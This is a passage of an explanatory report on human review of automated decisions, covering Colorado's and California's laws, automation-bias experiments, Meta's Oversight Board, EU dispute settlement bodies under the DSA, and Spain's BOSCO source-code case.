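If the employer rebuts the presumption, the law no longer covers the decision and the candidate loses her right to a review. That is reasonable if the manager's own assessment was sound, but she would also have no way under this law to challenge an assessment that was well documented and independent of the software but still wrong.

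When the law applies, the company has 30 days after an adverse decision to explain the software's role. Under the adopted rules, it must confirm a request for human review within ten days and complete the review, without AI assistance, within 45 days.

However, the company owes a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". According to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), relevant factors include the harm to the person, the cost of the review and whether qualified staff are available, and a company that refuses must support its refusal with specific evidence. The October draft presumed a review to be reasonable if the decision severely and irreversibly denied someone a basic need, such as food or shelter. Most rejected job applicants wouldn't meet that standard, and a company that rejects 10,000 of them a year could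 readily argue that reviews would cost too much.

The two states' laws differ in what the human does and when:

| | California's privacy regulations | California's No Robo Bosses Act | Colorado's SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | 1 January 2027 | 1 July 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Software's role | Replaces or substantially replaces a human | Main basis for discipline or dismissal | Materially influences an adverse decision |
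| Human's task | Hear an appeal, unless the business offers an opt-out | Corroborate the output | Reconsider the decision on request |
| Authority | Can overturn the decision | Can stop the employer from using the output | Can approve, change or override the decision |
| Main deadline | 15 business days to honour an opt-out | Before the employer uses the output | 45 days to complete the review |
| Enforcement | The state's privacy agency and attorney general | The labor commissioner and prosecutors, probably also employees seeking penalties | The attorney general |

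Neither of the two laws with a January deadline would help the tenants whose letters a committee's tool misfiled, because the tool makes no decision about them. Colorado's law also excludes tools that only summarise, organise or route information for a human. It probably wouldn't cover a Colorado version of Robodebt either. The law's list includes public benefits, but Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) reports that the Department of Law's letter accompanying the October draft said the Act doesn't apply to state and local governments.

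### Colorado's law without enforcement

If Aisha lives in Denver in 2027 and her bank ignores her request for a review, she can't sue under the new law, because only the attorney general can enforce it. The attorney general must usually give the bank 60 days to correct a violation first, unless it was knowing or repeated. This requirement expires in 2030. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee. Aisha could still sue under older laws, for instance if she suspected discrimination, but a wrong income figure isn't discrimination.

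For now, Colorado's attorney general can't open investigations or enforcement cases under the state's original AI law or the law that replaced it. The AI company xAI sued over the original law, and the US Department of Justice joined the case in April 2026. On 27 April the court approved the restriction in an order agreed between the parties. xAI has 28 days after the state adopts its final rules to ask for an injunction, and the restriction lasts until 14 days after the court rules on that request.

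Lawyers describe the order differently. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) presents it as a delay, whereas Legal 500 describes it as covering violations that occur before the 14 days end. If Legal 500 is right, a company that refuses reviews early in 2027 may never be penalized for it. The law remains valid, so companies still have to comply, even though nobody can currently enforce it.

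After their adoption, the rules still needed some formal steps, including a legal opinion from the attorney general, and they become final 20 days after publication. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The department had said only that it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw objected that this statement isn't binding and doesn't define its terms. The objection is fair, and consumers could raise it too, since most refused reviews will be neither egregious nor provably intentional.

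### Do people catch the machine's mistakes?

All these laws rely on human reviewers to notice when software is wrong. Psychologists have found that people tend to give a machine's suggestion too much weight or stop looking for evidence against it, which they call automation bias. Article 14 of the AI Act names this bias and requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of it.

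Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested 27 radiologists, who each read 50 mammograms and assigned them to standard categories of suspicion. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting the categories, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions and made 12 of them wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms the radiologists categorized correctly.

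| Radiologists | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the best group was wrong more often than right after an incorrect suggestion. These reviewers would have passed California's three-part test, because they knew what the output meant, had the image in front of them, and were free to choose another category. Reading a few dozen mammograms in an experiment isn't the same as clinical work, where a wrong answer has consequences and colleagues may read the same image, but the difference between the columns is still too large to dismiss.

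*No Thoughts Just AI* (2025) reports similar results in hiring. Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 occupations using simulated AI recommendations. Without AI, or with neutral recommendations, participants chose candidates of different races at about equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants also favoured that group in up to 90 percent of cases. The main candidates were equally well qualified, and participants might have resisted a recommendation to hire somebody plainly worse. But discrimination often occurs between candidates who look equally good, and in those cases human review did little to prevent it.

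The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger experiment in which 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. The Centre reported in 2025 that participants were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair. The experiment directly tested the job that the AI Act gives to human overseers, and participants on average failed to do it.

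Evidence from outside the laboratory is more mixed. From 2014, Poland used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. This suggests that the software's answer was final for most people, regardless of its formal status, although the figure doesn't show how many of the unchanged results were wrong.

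However, call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong, according to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020). The workers used the score to help decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate, and sometimes needed a supervisor's approval to override it. For a time, a technical fault produced some wrong scores, and the workers hadn't been told about it. The study compared the scores they saw with the ones they should have seen. The workers likely resisted the wrong scores because they had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records, so a wrong score could conflict with what they already knew.

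### Review that makes a bad system look safe

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies on human oversight. Green argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies are harmful because they make it easier to justify a faulty system. An agency that would never be allowed to let software cut benefits on its own may get permission to use the software by promising that an official will check each case. If the software makes a mistake, the agency can blame the official. Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist, calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

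The objection is strong against checking every output before a decision, which is what the No Robo Bosses Act requires when software is the main basis for a dismissal. It is weaker against review after a complaint, and some arithmetic shows why. Let $e$ be the share of decisions that are wrong, $c$ the share of wrong decisions that a reviewer corrects, and $f$ the share of right decisions that she changes by mistake. Her review reduces the number of errors only if

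$$e\,c>(1-e)\,f$$

A reviewer who corrects half of the wrong decisions but wrongly reverses 4 percent of the right ones can add more errors than she removes. If she checks 1,000 decisions by a system that is wrong 5 percent of the time, she corrects 25 of the 50 errors but reverses 38 of the 950 right decisions, so the agency ends up with 63 wrong decisions instead of 50.

Now assume that the same reviewer hears 1,000 complaints and that 30 percent of the decisions are wrong, since people who complain often have a reason. She corrects 150 of the 300 errors and wrongly changes 28 of the 700 correct decisions. Her skill is the same, but it is more useful in these cases. She would probably also catch more than half of the errors, because a complainant can bring a payslip or a medical record that the software never had. The experiments on automation bias don't test this, because nobody in them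 tells the reviewer that the machine is wrong.

A right to reconsideration is worth having even if routine checking isn't. But it doesn't help people who don't complain, and an agency shouldn't be allowed to use a bad system just because it offers appeals. Unlike Colorado's law, Green's proposal would require agencies to show evidence beforehand that an algorithm suits the task and that the planned oversight works, and then to get public approval.

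The conditions for a useful review follow fairly directly from the evidence. The reviewer needs information that didn't come from the software, as the workers in Allegheny County had. It would also help if she formed her own view before seeing the score, although she will already know the contested result. She shouldn't have made the original decision or work under the person who did. Colorado's August draft required this wherever feasible and would also have protected reviewers from retaliation, according to Duane Morris (2026). She also needs far more time for a contested dismissal than the median of 19 seconds per answer in the evaluation of Consult.

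An agency can also measure whether its reviewers notice errors. Airports do this with baggage screeners by inserting images of fake weapons among the real X-rays. A benefits office could add 50 invented cases containing known errors to its reviewers' work and remove them before any letters went out. If the reviewers caught the errors in 30 cases, the estimated detection rate would be 60 percent, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

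Such a test would make the usual statistics much easier to interpret. An office that overturns 1 percent of contested decisions may have excellent software or reviewers who agree with almost everything. If those reviewers also missed most of the planted errors, the low overturn rate would be no reason to trust the software.

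## Meta's Oversight Board and Europe's dispute settlement bodies

Software makes far more decisions about people at social media companies than at any benefits office. It scans posts as users upload them and removes many before anyone has complained. Users who disagree with a decision can turn to two kinds of outside body. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, set up the Oversight Board, which issues a few dozen binding rulings a year. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act (DSA) provides for certified dispute settlement bodies, which issue thousands of rulings that platforms do not have to follow.

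Two cases about AI-made videos show the difference between binding and non-binding decisions. The Oversight Board found in *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026) that a deepfake of a local politician contained hate speech against refugees, so Meta had to take it down. In March 2026, a non-profit group complained to Appeals Centre Europe, one of the EU's certified bodies, about a TikTok video in which a real newsreader appeared to announce Russian missile launches in an AI-made voice. The Centre agreed that the video broke TikTok's rules, but the video was still online in mid-April, according to the Centre's *Transparency Report* (2026).

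### Who pays for the Board and who sits on it

The Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* traces the Board's origins to 2018, when Facebook faced anger over leaked personal data, hate speech in Myanmar and the removal of legitimate political speech and art. The Board took its first cases in October 2020.

Meta pays for the Board through an irrevocable trust, so it can't take back money it has put in. It contributed $130 million in 2019 and promised another $150 million in 2022. In May 2026 it added $13 million to keep the Board running through 2028, according to CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028*. CNA describes a 2024 commitment as at least $30 million a year for three years, but the Board's annual report mentions a single contribution of $30 million.

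The trust protects the Board only until the money runs out, when the Board has to ask Meta for more. Shortly before the latest payment, the newsletter Platformer reported that Meta was considering abandoning the Board, according to Social Media Today's *Meta reaffirms funding for Oversight Board*. Members who want the Board to survive therefore have a reason not to annoy Meta too much. Still, they don't seem to have been very timid, since in April 2025 they publicly criticised Meta for "hastily" ending its US fact-checking programme.

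Facebook picked the first four co-chairs, who then helped it choose the other founding members. Since then the Board has selected its own new members, whom the trustees formally appoint. Members serve up to three terms of three years. The trustees can remove them for misconduct but not for how they rule.

A user must go through Meta's own appeals before turning to the Board. A committee of Board members picks the cases, looking for difficult ones that could affect many people. Meta can also refer cases. A panel of five members decides each standard case. The full Board reviews the panel's draft decision and can send the case to a new panel.

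Meta's charter for the Oversight Board requires the company to carry out a ruling on an individual post unless doing so could break the law. Meta must also consider whether it can feasibly apply the ruling to identical posts in a similar context. The Board's recommendations about Meta's rules or software are advisory, and Meta only has to respond publicly within 60 days, which is a form of comply or explain. The obligation to carry out rulings comes from the charter, not a statute, so a user whose post Meta failed to restore would probably struggle to enforce the ruling in court.

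### Sixty-five decisions from half a million appeals

The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2026) counts 558,235 appeals in 2024, including eight cases that Meta referred. The Board issued 65 decisions, or about one for every 8,600 appeals. Thirty-two were standard, 31 were summary and two were expedited decisions on urgent events.

The report gives no overall overturn rate, but we can work out a minimum. The Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* explains that the Board issues a summary decision when Meta changes its mind after the Board has selected a case. Meta therefore conceded that it had been wrong in at least 31 of the 65 cases, or 48 percent. The error rate across all of Meta's moderation decisions could be very different, because users appeal decisions they think are mistaken and the Board picks the cases that interest it.

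Someone has to choose which cases to hear when there are 8,600 appeals for each decision, and a case about a widespread fault helps more people than a typical one. Critics object that a body choosing its own cases can pursue favourite subjects and avoid awkward ones. The Board could also briefly check a random sample of appeals, without writing opinions, to estimate the share of appealed decisions that were wrong.

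A random sample would still miss people who never appeal. In 2024, a third of the cases came from users in the United States and Canada, and only 3 percent came from sub-Saharan Africa.

### From one breast cancer post to a better classifier

One of the Board's first cases shows how its binding and advisory powers can work together. In October 2020 a user in Brazil posted a picture on Instagram about the symptoms of breast cancer. Five of its eight photographs showed uncovered nipples, and software removed the post for nudity, although Facebook's rules expressly allowed such images for breast cancer awareness.

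After the Board selected the case, the company admitted the mistake, restored the post, and argued that there was nothing left to decide. A similar concession had undercut Madeleine Masterton's Robodebt case, but the Board refused to drop this one. In January 2021 it ruled that the removal had been wrong and recommended that the company improve how its software reads text in images, tell users when software has removed a post, and audit a random sample of automated removals.

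Meta improved the software that looks for signs of breast cancer awareness in text and pictures. The Board's binding ruling covered only one post, which was already back online, but its advice affected thousands more. According to figures Meta gave the Board, the changes meant that in about a month of 2023, a few thousand posts that Instagram would previously have removed automatically went to human reviewers instead. The figures don't show how many of those posts the reviewers kept up.

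The changes didn't prevent every such mistake. The Board later dealt with a Facebook video about breast self-examination that Meta had removed and then restored. Users also continued to complain about hidden automation. In June 2026 the Board decided its first case about a banned account, upholding the ban on an Instagram account with 70,000 followers whose owner had threatened a journalist. According to Punto Informatico's *L'Oversight Board di Meta critica i ban e chiede più trasparenza*, the Board had received more than 750 public comments, many from people who said that Meta had banned them without an explanation or any human review. The Board suggested that Meta tell users when it uses AI to penalise an account. It had asked for a similar notice about removed posts more than five years earlier.

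### A recommendation that Meta refused

In January 2023 Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents in a speech streamed on Facebook, telling them to choose between the legal system and a bat. Meta decided that the video broke its rules on inciting violence but was newsworthy enough to leave up. Although people rather than an automated system made this decision, the case shows the limits of the Board's power.

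In June the Board ruled that Meta had to remove the video and recommended suspending Hun Sen's Facebook and Instagram accounts for six months. Meta removed the video. Cambodia held a general election in July, and in August Meta declined to suspend the accounts, saying that suspension would be inconsistent with its policies, including its policy on public figures during civil unrest.

The binding part of the decision concerned a speech that many Cambodians had already seen. Meta refused the part that would have affected what Hun Sen could say to them next. There is a case for Meta's caution, since a foreign company that silences a head of government before an election is also interfering in politics. But Meta had to answer publicly, so others can judge whether its reason was good enough.

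### How much of the advice Meta follows

The Board's annual report states that Meta has implemented, is working on or already does 74 percent of what the Board recommended between 2021 and August 2025. The details are less impressive:

| Status on 18 August 2025 | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Published information shows that Meta implemented it | 60 |
| Published information shows that Meta partly implemented it | 47 |
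| Meta reports progress | 89 |
| Meta says it has done it or already does it, but hasn't published proof | 47 |
| Meta declined after studying whether it was feasible | 12 |
| Meta declined | 34 |
| Meta left it out of its response or reframed it | 26 |

The rows add up to 315, although the Board says it made 317 recommendations, and the first four rows come to 77 percent, not 74. These differences are small. More importantly, published information shows full implementation for only 19 percent, or 34 percent including partial implementation, so Social Media Today greatly overstated the rate when it said Meta "ultimately implemented 75%." Meta declined, omitted or reframed about 23 percent.

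The Board made this assessment of its own influence, so it has an interest in a high figure, but it asks for proof rather than taking Meta's word. According to Meta's own *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026), the company had answered 326 recommendations by the end of 2025, though an answer can be a refusal.

Meta has left some of the Board's advice unfinished for years. After Brazil's 2022 election, the Board asked Meta to publish measures of how well it protects elections. In October 2026 the Oversight Board (2026) complained that Meta still publishes figures such as the number of accounts it has removed, which don't show whether it removed the right ones. By then Meta had wrongly restricted advertising accounts belonging to Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, and an account of No Kings, an American protest movement, shortly before elections in both countries.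 Combs (2026) reports in *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* that Meta blamed technical glitches. Without the measures the Board requested, outsiders can't tell how common these glitches are.

When Meta follows the Board's advice, the effects can be large. On the Board's recommendation, it now lets users avoid a penalty for a first minor violation by completing an educational exercise. Nearly three million people began the exercise in three months of 2025 and more than 80 percent finished, so roughly 2.4 million avoided a penalty. The change made the system more lenient, but it didn't establish whether those users had broken a rule.

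The evidence on another change is weaker. Meta used to remove most posts that applied the Arabic word "shaheed", loosely "martyr", to people on its list of dangerous individuals. The Board found that after Meta relaxed the rule, the daily number of posts that contained the word and had over 50,000 views rose by 19.5 percent. The new rule may well explain the increase, but events in the Middle East could also have led people to use the word more.

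### Complaints under Article 20

EU law gives people a right to challenge moderation that doesn't depend on Meta's goodwill. When a large platform removes or restricts a post, it must send the user a statement of reasons. According to *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU*, this must cover what the platform did, whether it used automated systems, and whether it considers the post illegal or contrary to its own terms. The Board has been asking Meta to give users this notice.

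Article 20 of the DSA requires platforms, except small companies, to run a free internal complaints system. Users have at least six months to complain. So do people who reported a post that the platform left up, as *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025) explains for advertisements. The platform must answer in a "timely" manner, but the Act sets no deadline in days. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions, and a platform may not leave them to software alone.

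Human review of an automated decision achieves little if the reviewer has only the information the software had. In October 2025 the European Commission provisionally found that people appealing on Facebook and Instagram couldn't explain why they disagreed or submit evidence. Someone who had posted a nude photograph for medical reasons, for example, had no way to say so. On 30 November 2026 the Commission made a set of Meta's commitments legally binding. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* reports that Meta has four months to add a text box and let users attach up to three files.

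Meta's promises spare it a possible fine. Ströbele Romero (2026) objects in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* that they do not solve the problem of unjustified account suspensions.

A platform can also run a complaints system that decides almost no appeals. According to Automattic's *Report Appeals*, people made 161 appeals in the first half of 2025 about how Tumblr, the blogging site Automattic owns, had handled their reports. Tumblr rejected two and classed the other 159 as invalid. Perhaps most of those people used the wrong form, but nobody outside the company can check.

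### Certified bodies under Article 21

Under Article 21, someone who disagrees with a platform's decision can take the dispute to an outside body without first complaining to the platform. Each EU country has a Digital Services Coordinator, a regulator that can certify such bodies for up to five years at a time. A body must be independent of platforms and users, have the necessary expertise, and publish fair rules. It can't pay its staff according to who wins. It normally has 90 days to decide, or 180 for very complex disputes.

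The fee rules favour users, who pay nothing or a nominal amount. If the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees and refunds the user's reasonable expenses. If the platform wins, it can't recover its costs unless the user clearly acted in bad faith. The body may not charge platforms more than it spends on handling the dispute.

The decisions of Europe's dispute settlement bodies are only advisory. A platform must engage with the procedure in good faith, but it doesn't have to follow the decision or publish its reasons for refusing. Users can go to court at any stage.

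Appeals Centre Europe, which Ireland's regulator certified in 2024, covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. It examines whether a platform followed its own policies, and considers human rights where those policies allow. Abiri objects to the Oversight Board on the grounds that court-like procedures may justify how a company moderates speech, but not its power to do so. The Centre leaves this objection largely unanswered, because the companies still write most of the rules it applies. However, the right to challenge a removal has a public basis that the Board lacks, because elected legislators passed the DSA.

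### Winning by default

The Centre received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, and about 12,400 fell within its remit. It decided 10,285 of these by the end of March, taking an average of 65 days. Users won 88 percent of the decided disputes, but mostly because the platform had sent no evidence. If a platform doesn't supply the disputed post within 30 days, the Centre can decide for the user by default, and it did so in 7,378 cases (72 percent of its decisions).

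In the other 2,907, the Centre examined the content and disagreed with the platform 59 percent of the time. The rates differed by platform and by type of dispute:

| Platform | Disputes within the remit | Removed posts: decisions overturned | Posts left up: decisions overturned | Suspended accounts: decisions overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 5,194 | 187 of 341 (55%) | 329 of 599 (55%) | 25 of 56 (45%) |
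| Instagram | 4,955 | 78 of 167 (47%) | 547 of 770 (71%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| TikTok | 1,738 | 41 of 83 (49%) | 353 of 564 (63%) | 14 of 56 (25%) |
| YouTube | 488 | Not given | 121 of 227 (53%) | Not given |

All these figures come from the Centre itself. It also published figures for November 2024 to August 2025, when it received nearly 10,000 disputes. RTÉ quotes the Centre as saying that more than three quarters of its decisions in that period overturned the platform's decision, a share that again includes defaults. Because the two periods overlap, adding their totals would count some disputes twice.

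The 59 percent is an unreliable estimate of how often the platforms were wrong, even in the disputes that reached the Centre. The true share could be anywhere from 17 percent, if they were right in every case where they sent nothing, to 88 percent, if they were wrong in all of those cases.

Three campaign groups also raised the overall overturn rate substantially. They brought more than 1,000 of the disputes in which the Centre saw the content, and it overturned the platform's decision in 68 percent of them. The rate for everyone else was about 54 percent. The groups look for posts that break the rules, so they should win more often than someone who is simply upset about a removal.

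Defaults were most common when users wanted a suspended account back. Meta sent the relevant content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 such disputes. The Centre asks for the last post that broke the rules, and platforms sometimes reply that they can't find it. Some suspensions may rest on an account's behaviour rather than a particular post, which would explain part of the problem, but a platform that has banned someone ought to have kept the evidence.

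A default ruling is meant to penalise a party that withholds evidence, just as food additive law refuses approval to applicants who do so. Under Article 21, however, a platform can withhold the post, lose by default and then ignore the ruling. The user then has a decision in her favour, but her account is still suspended and nobody has determined whether she broke the rules. The Centre reports hearing from frustrated users every week.

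### Which platforms comply

Nobody can calculate a proper compliance rate for each platform, because the platforms don't consistently tell the Centre what they did, but some individual outcomes are known. Meta restored a nude picture by a Czech photographer, with the nipples blurred as the rules require. TikTok restored a Romanian user's account after the Centre found that the post behind the suspension wasn't hate speech. YouTube signed an agreement to share data and has begun sending posts, but maintains that comments fall outside the DSA.

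The three campaign groups' disputes give the best idea of compliance, which was very poor. The Centre sent Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube more than 1,000 decisions and knows of only "a handful" that they implemented. In the other cases, the platforms rejected the decision or didn't reply.

The Centre presumably means the decisions that went against the platforms, since the others required no action. At a 68 percent overturn rate, that would be about 680 decisions. If "a handful" means ten, the platforms followed about 1.5 percent of them. The real figure could be higher, because a platform may remove a post without telling anyone.

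### Fees and forum shopping

Platforms might object that the Centre has a reason to find against them. It earns a fee for each case, and users choose which certified body to approach and will prefer one that tends to agree with them. A body seeking more cases could therefore become too generous to users. Lawyers use the term "forum shopping" for seeking out a sympathetic tribunal.

The DSA offers some protection against this. A body's fees can't exceed its costs, a regulator can withdraw its certificate, and a platform may refuse to take part if another body has already settled a dispute about the same post on the same grounds. The harm is also limited as long as platforms can ignore the rulings.

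The Centre doesn't seem to side with users by default. It agreed with the platforms in 69 percent of disputes about misinformation they had left up, and in about two thirds of disputes over suspended accounts. It doesn't seem to favour Meta either, although it started with a grant from the Oversight Board's trust, which Meta funds. Regulators could test more directly whether some certified bodies are more generous to users by sending the same hundred posts to several of them and comparing the decisions.

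Users pay nothing to submit a dispute to the Centre, so groups can file in bulk. Vigilia Tech submitted hundreds of disputes about racist abuse on Instagram after a football match between Liverpool and Galatasaray in March 2026. The Centre overturned Meta's decision in all 20 of the cases it had reviewed, but some of the posts stayed online.

The fees probably give platforms little reason to moderate better. The Centre announced a charge of €95 per case when it launched. Even if it had charged this for all 10,285 decisions, the platforms would together have paid less than €1 million.

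### A few binding rulings or many advisory ones

Suppose that a body makes $n$ rulings against platforms and that platforms follow a share $k$ of them. The number of corrected decisions is then

$$n\times k$$

For the Oversight Board, $k$ should be close to 1, but $n$ was at most 65 in 2024, setting aside that some decisions cover several posts. The Centre overturned 1,714 decisions after looking at the content. It would correct as many as the Board if platforms followed

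$$\frac{65}{1{,}714}\approx3.8\%$$

of its rulings, or about one in 26. If they follow only 1.5 percent, as the campaign groups' cases might suggest, the Centre corrects about 26 decisions and the Board does better. But if they followed even one ruling in ten, the Centre would correct about 171. The comparison is rough, since the Board takes cases from all over the world and the figures cover different periods.

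Both numbers are far smaller than the millions of people affected by the Board's advice on penalties. Meta was free to reject that advice, so it is hard to blame the Centre's poor results only on its lack of binding power. The Board made 48 recommendations in 2024, few enough for senior staff to consider each one, and Meta had to answer every one in public. The Centre sends thousands of decisions to the platform and the user, and a platform that ignores one seldom has to explain why to anyone else. Meta also created the Board and benefits from its reputation, while no platform chose to have the Centre.

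Requiring platforms to publish reasons for each refusal would make the Centre's rulings more like the Board's recommendations. With thousands of disputes, platforms would probably answer in stock phrases, but the Centre could still use these to count refusals and show which rules they concerned.

The DSA offers another way to make many small rulings matter. Very large platforms must reduce the "systemic risks" they create, and Article 35 lists following the decisions of certified bodies as one way to do so. In March 2026 the Commission and the national regulators asked the Centre for evidence about such risks. It described the disputes brought by digiQ, a Slovak group that had reported attacks on Roma, migrants, and religious and sexual minorities. The Centre found that 84 percent of the posts it had reviewed in these disputes broke the platforms' own rules on hate speech. Most were in Slovak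 and had escaped the platforms' automated filters or had never been checked. The Commission can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover for breaching the DSA. It is unlikely to do so over one ignored ruling, but hundreds of ignored rulings on Slovak posts would be good evidence that a platform's filters don't work in that language.

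## Spain's BOSCO case: journalists seek an algorithm's source code

BOSCO, the program that checks applications for Spain's electricity discount, gives unsuccessful applicants no reasons, so they have little information to base a complaint on. In September 2018 Civio, a Spanish journalism foundation, asked the government for BOSCO's source code, the instructions that programmers wrote for it. Civio won the right to see the code seven years later.

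### How BOSCO decides

The discount takes 35 percent off the energy charge for consumers classed as vulnerable and 50 percent for those classed as severely vulnerable. A household generally qualifies if its income is below a threshold, which can be higher if, for example, a member has a disability. Some groups qualify for the 35 percent discount at any income, including large families and certain pensioners on the minimum pension. The judgment of Spain's Supreme Court (Tribunal Supremo), *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), sets out these rules and the history of the dispute.

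People apply to an electricity company, which enters their details in BOSCO. The program, which the energy ministry put into service in November 2017, checks those details against official records such as tax data. The company sees one of three results: the applicant meets the requirements, she doesn't, or the program couldn't check. The company never sees the records, which protects her privacy but also means it can't explain a refusal.

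In November 2024 Spain's data protection authority classified BOSCO's result as an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. The arrangement resembles the SCHUFA case, in which a lender relied on a score that another organisation had calculated.

### Two programs for the same rules

The government changed the conditions for the discount in 2017, and existing recipients had to apply again. In 2018 Civio and Spain's competition regulator, the CNMC, launched a web application that let people check whether they qualified (CNMC, 2018). Thousands used it, and some then reported that BOSCO had turned them down even though Civio's application had found them eligible.

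In effect, Civio was checking one program against another. Two teams had translated the same rules into software, so if the programs gave different results for someone, either one team had made a mistake or the programs had been given different information, for instance because a user had typed in the wrong income. But the same discrepancy for many similar people would suggest that a team had translated the rules incorrectly.

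Civio told the court that it had found two such mistakes. BOSCO refused the discount to widows who should have received it, and it asked large families for a consent that the law didn't require. The second mistake is easy to write as a rule. The law gives the ordinary discount on one condition:

$$\text{large family}\Rightarrow\text{discount}$$

BOSCO, by Civio's account, added another:

$$\text{large family and consent}\Rightarrow\text{discount}$$

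The usual procedure requires consent from every household member over 14 who has legal capacity. A large family could presumably lose its discount because one teenager hadn't signed, even though nobody needed to check its income.

The number of people these mistakes affected is much harder to establish. AlgorithmWatch's *Spain* reports that half a million people didn't get the discount although they might have been eligible. Civio's *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019) counts 1.1 million recipients out of 5.5 million potential ones, when the previous government had expected 2.5 million recipients. Neither gap measures BOSCO's error rate, because some eligible people never applied, and Civio also blamed the complicated procedure and the lack of information about refusals.

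### Seven years of requests

Civio asked for the technical specification, the test results, the source code in use at the time, and anything else that would show how BOSCO worked. According to FSFE (2026), a group that promotes free software, Civio wanted to confirm what applicants had reported and look for other faults.

The ministry didn't reply, which counts as a refusal under Spanish law. It gave reasons only after Civio complained to the Council of Transparency and Good Governance, the national freedom of information authority. One of its arguments was that source code isn't public information because it is neither "contents" nor a "document".

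The Council's decisions bind ministries unless a court overturns them, but it can't fine a ministry that ignores one. In February 2019 the Council ordered the ministry to hand over everything except the source code within ten working days. The ministry supplied a functional analysis, which describes what the program does, and a set of test cases. Civio went to court to get the source code.

| Stage | Intellectual property | Security | Understanding the decision | Result |
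|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry, 2018 | Others could copy the program | Disclosure would help attackers | No public interest outweighs the risks | No access |
| Transparency Council, 2019 | Copyright protects the code | The ministry hasn't justified this objection | Specifications and test results help the public check the government | Access to everything except the code |
| Central administrative court, 2021 | Copyright protects the code | Attackers could reach sensitive data | The documents are enough, and applicants can appeal | No access to the code |
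| National High Court, 2024 | Copyright is enough to refuse access | Attackers could reach sensitive data | Courts can still review each refusal | No access to the code |
| Supreme Court, 2025 | Copyright matters less for a program the state made for public use | The risk is too general to justify secrecy | People need the code to check the program against the law | Full access to the code |

The ministry made a better case on security in court than it had before the Council. The official whose unit ran BOSCO warned that an attacker with the code could find a flaw nobody else knew about. The attacker might then read or alter records about people's income, disabilities or experience of domestic violence, or use the ministry's computers to mine cryptocurrency. Spain's National Cryptologic Centre agreed that revealing source code makes the flaws in any program more serious.

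The first court also thought that Civio didn't need the code, because the two documents showed how BOSCO worked. But a functional analysis can be correct even if a programmer has made a mistake in carrying it out. Test cases can reveal such mistakes, but only if someone has thought of the right cases. The rules in the judgment contain at least nine yes-or-no conditions, such as whether someone in the household has a disability or whether the applicant belongs to a large family. These allow

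$$2^9=512$$

combinations before anyone considers income. Some will hardly ever occur, but a short list of tests will miss many of the others, and an error is most likely to survive in a combination the testers didn't think of.

### Why the Supreme Court disagreed

By the time Civio's case reached the Supreme Court, the Council had changed its view of access to algorithms and no longer defended its 2019 decision, but the government's lawyers continued to defend the case without the Council.

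Spain's transparency law lets officials limit access to information to protect interests such as public security and intellectual property, but they must weigh any harm against the public interest in disclosure. The Tribunal Supremo found that the National High Court had described the security risks without weighing them against that interest.

Civio lost part of its argument about copyright. Digital Freedom Fund's *Fighting for Algorithmic Transparency in Spain* explains that Civio believed software like BOSCO works in practice like a law and should be just as public. Spanish law gives no copyright in statutes or official decisions. The court answered that BOSCO was a computer program, not a law, so copyright applied. However, copyright mainly exists to reward creators and help them recover their costs. The ministry had built BOSCO because the discount rules required it, and wasn't selling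 it, so it had little to lose if Civio read the code.

The court accepted the experts' warning that revealing the code carried a security risk, but did not accept that this general risk justified secrecy. Otherwise, it reasoned, the government could withhold every program it owned. The court added that outside experts can find flaws early enough for officials to fix them, and that Spain had published the code of Radar COVID, its contact-tracing app.

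These arguments are somewhat at odds with the safeguards that the court suggested. To prevent misuse, the government could forbid Civio to distribute the code or require it to keep the code confidential, but then far fewer people would look for flaws. The ruling still seems right, because giving the code to one foundation on those terms is much less dangerous than putting it on the internet.

The government's best argument was that applicants don't need to understand the software, because the conditions for the discount are in published rules and anyone refused can complain to the consumer authorities and prove that she meets those conditions. That might work for an applicant with good records and some knowledge of the law. But an applicant who isn't given reasons has to guess which condition she supposedly failed. Her complaint also leaves the program unchanged, so it may refuse other widows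 too. The court stressed that a program can repeat an error across many cases, and pointed out that no independent authority was supervising such programs.

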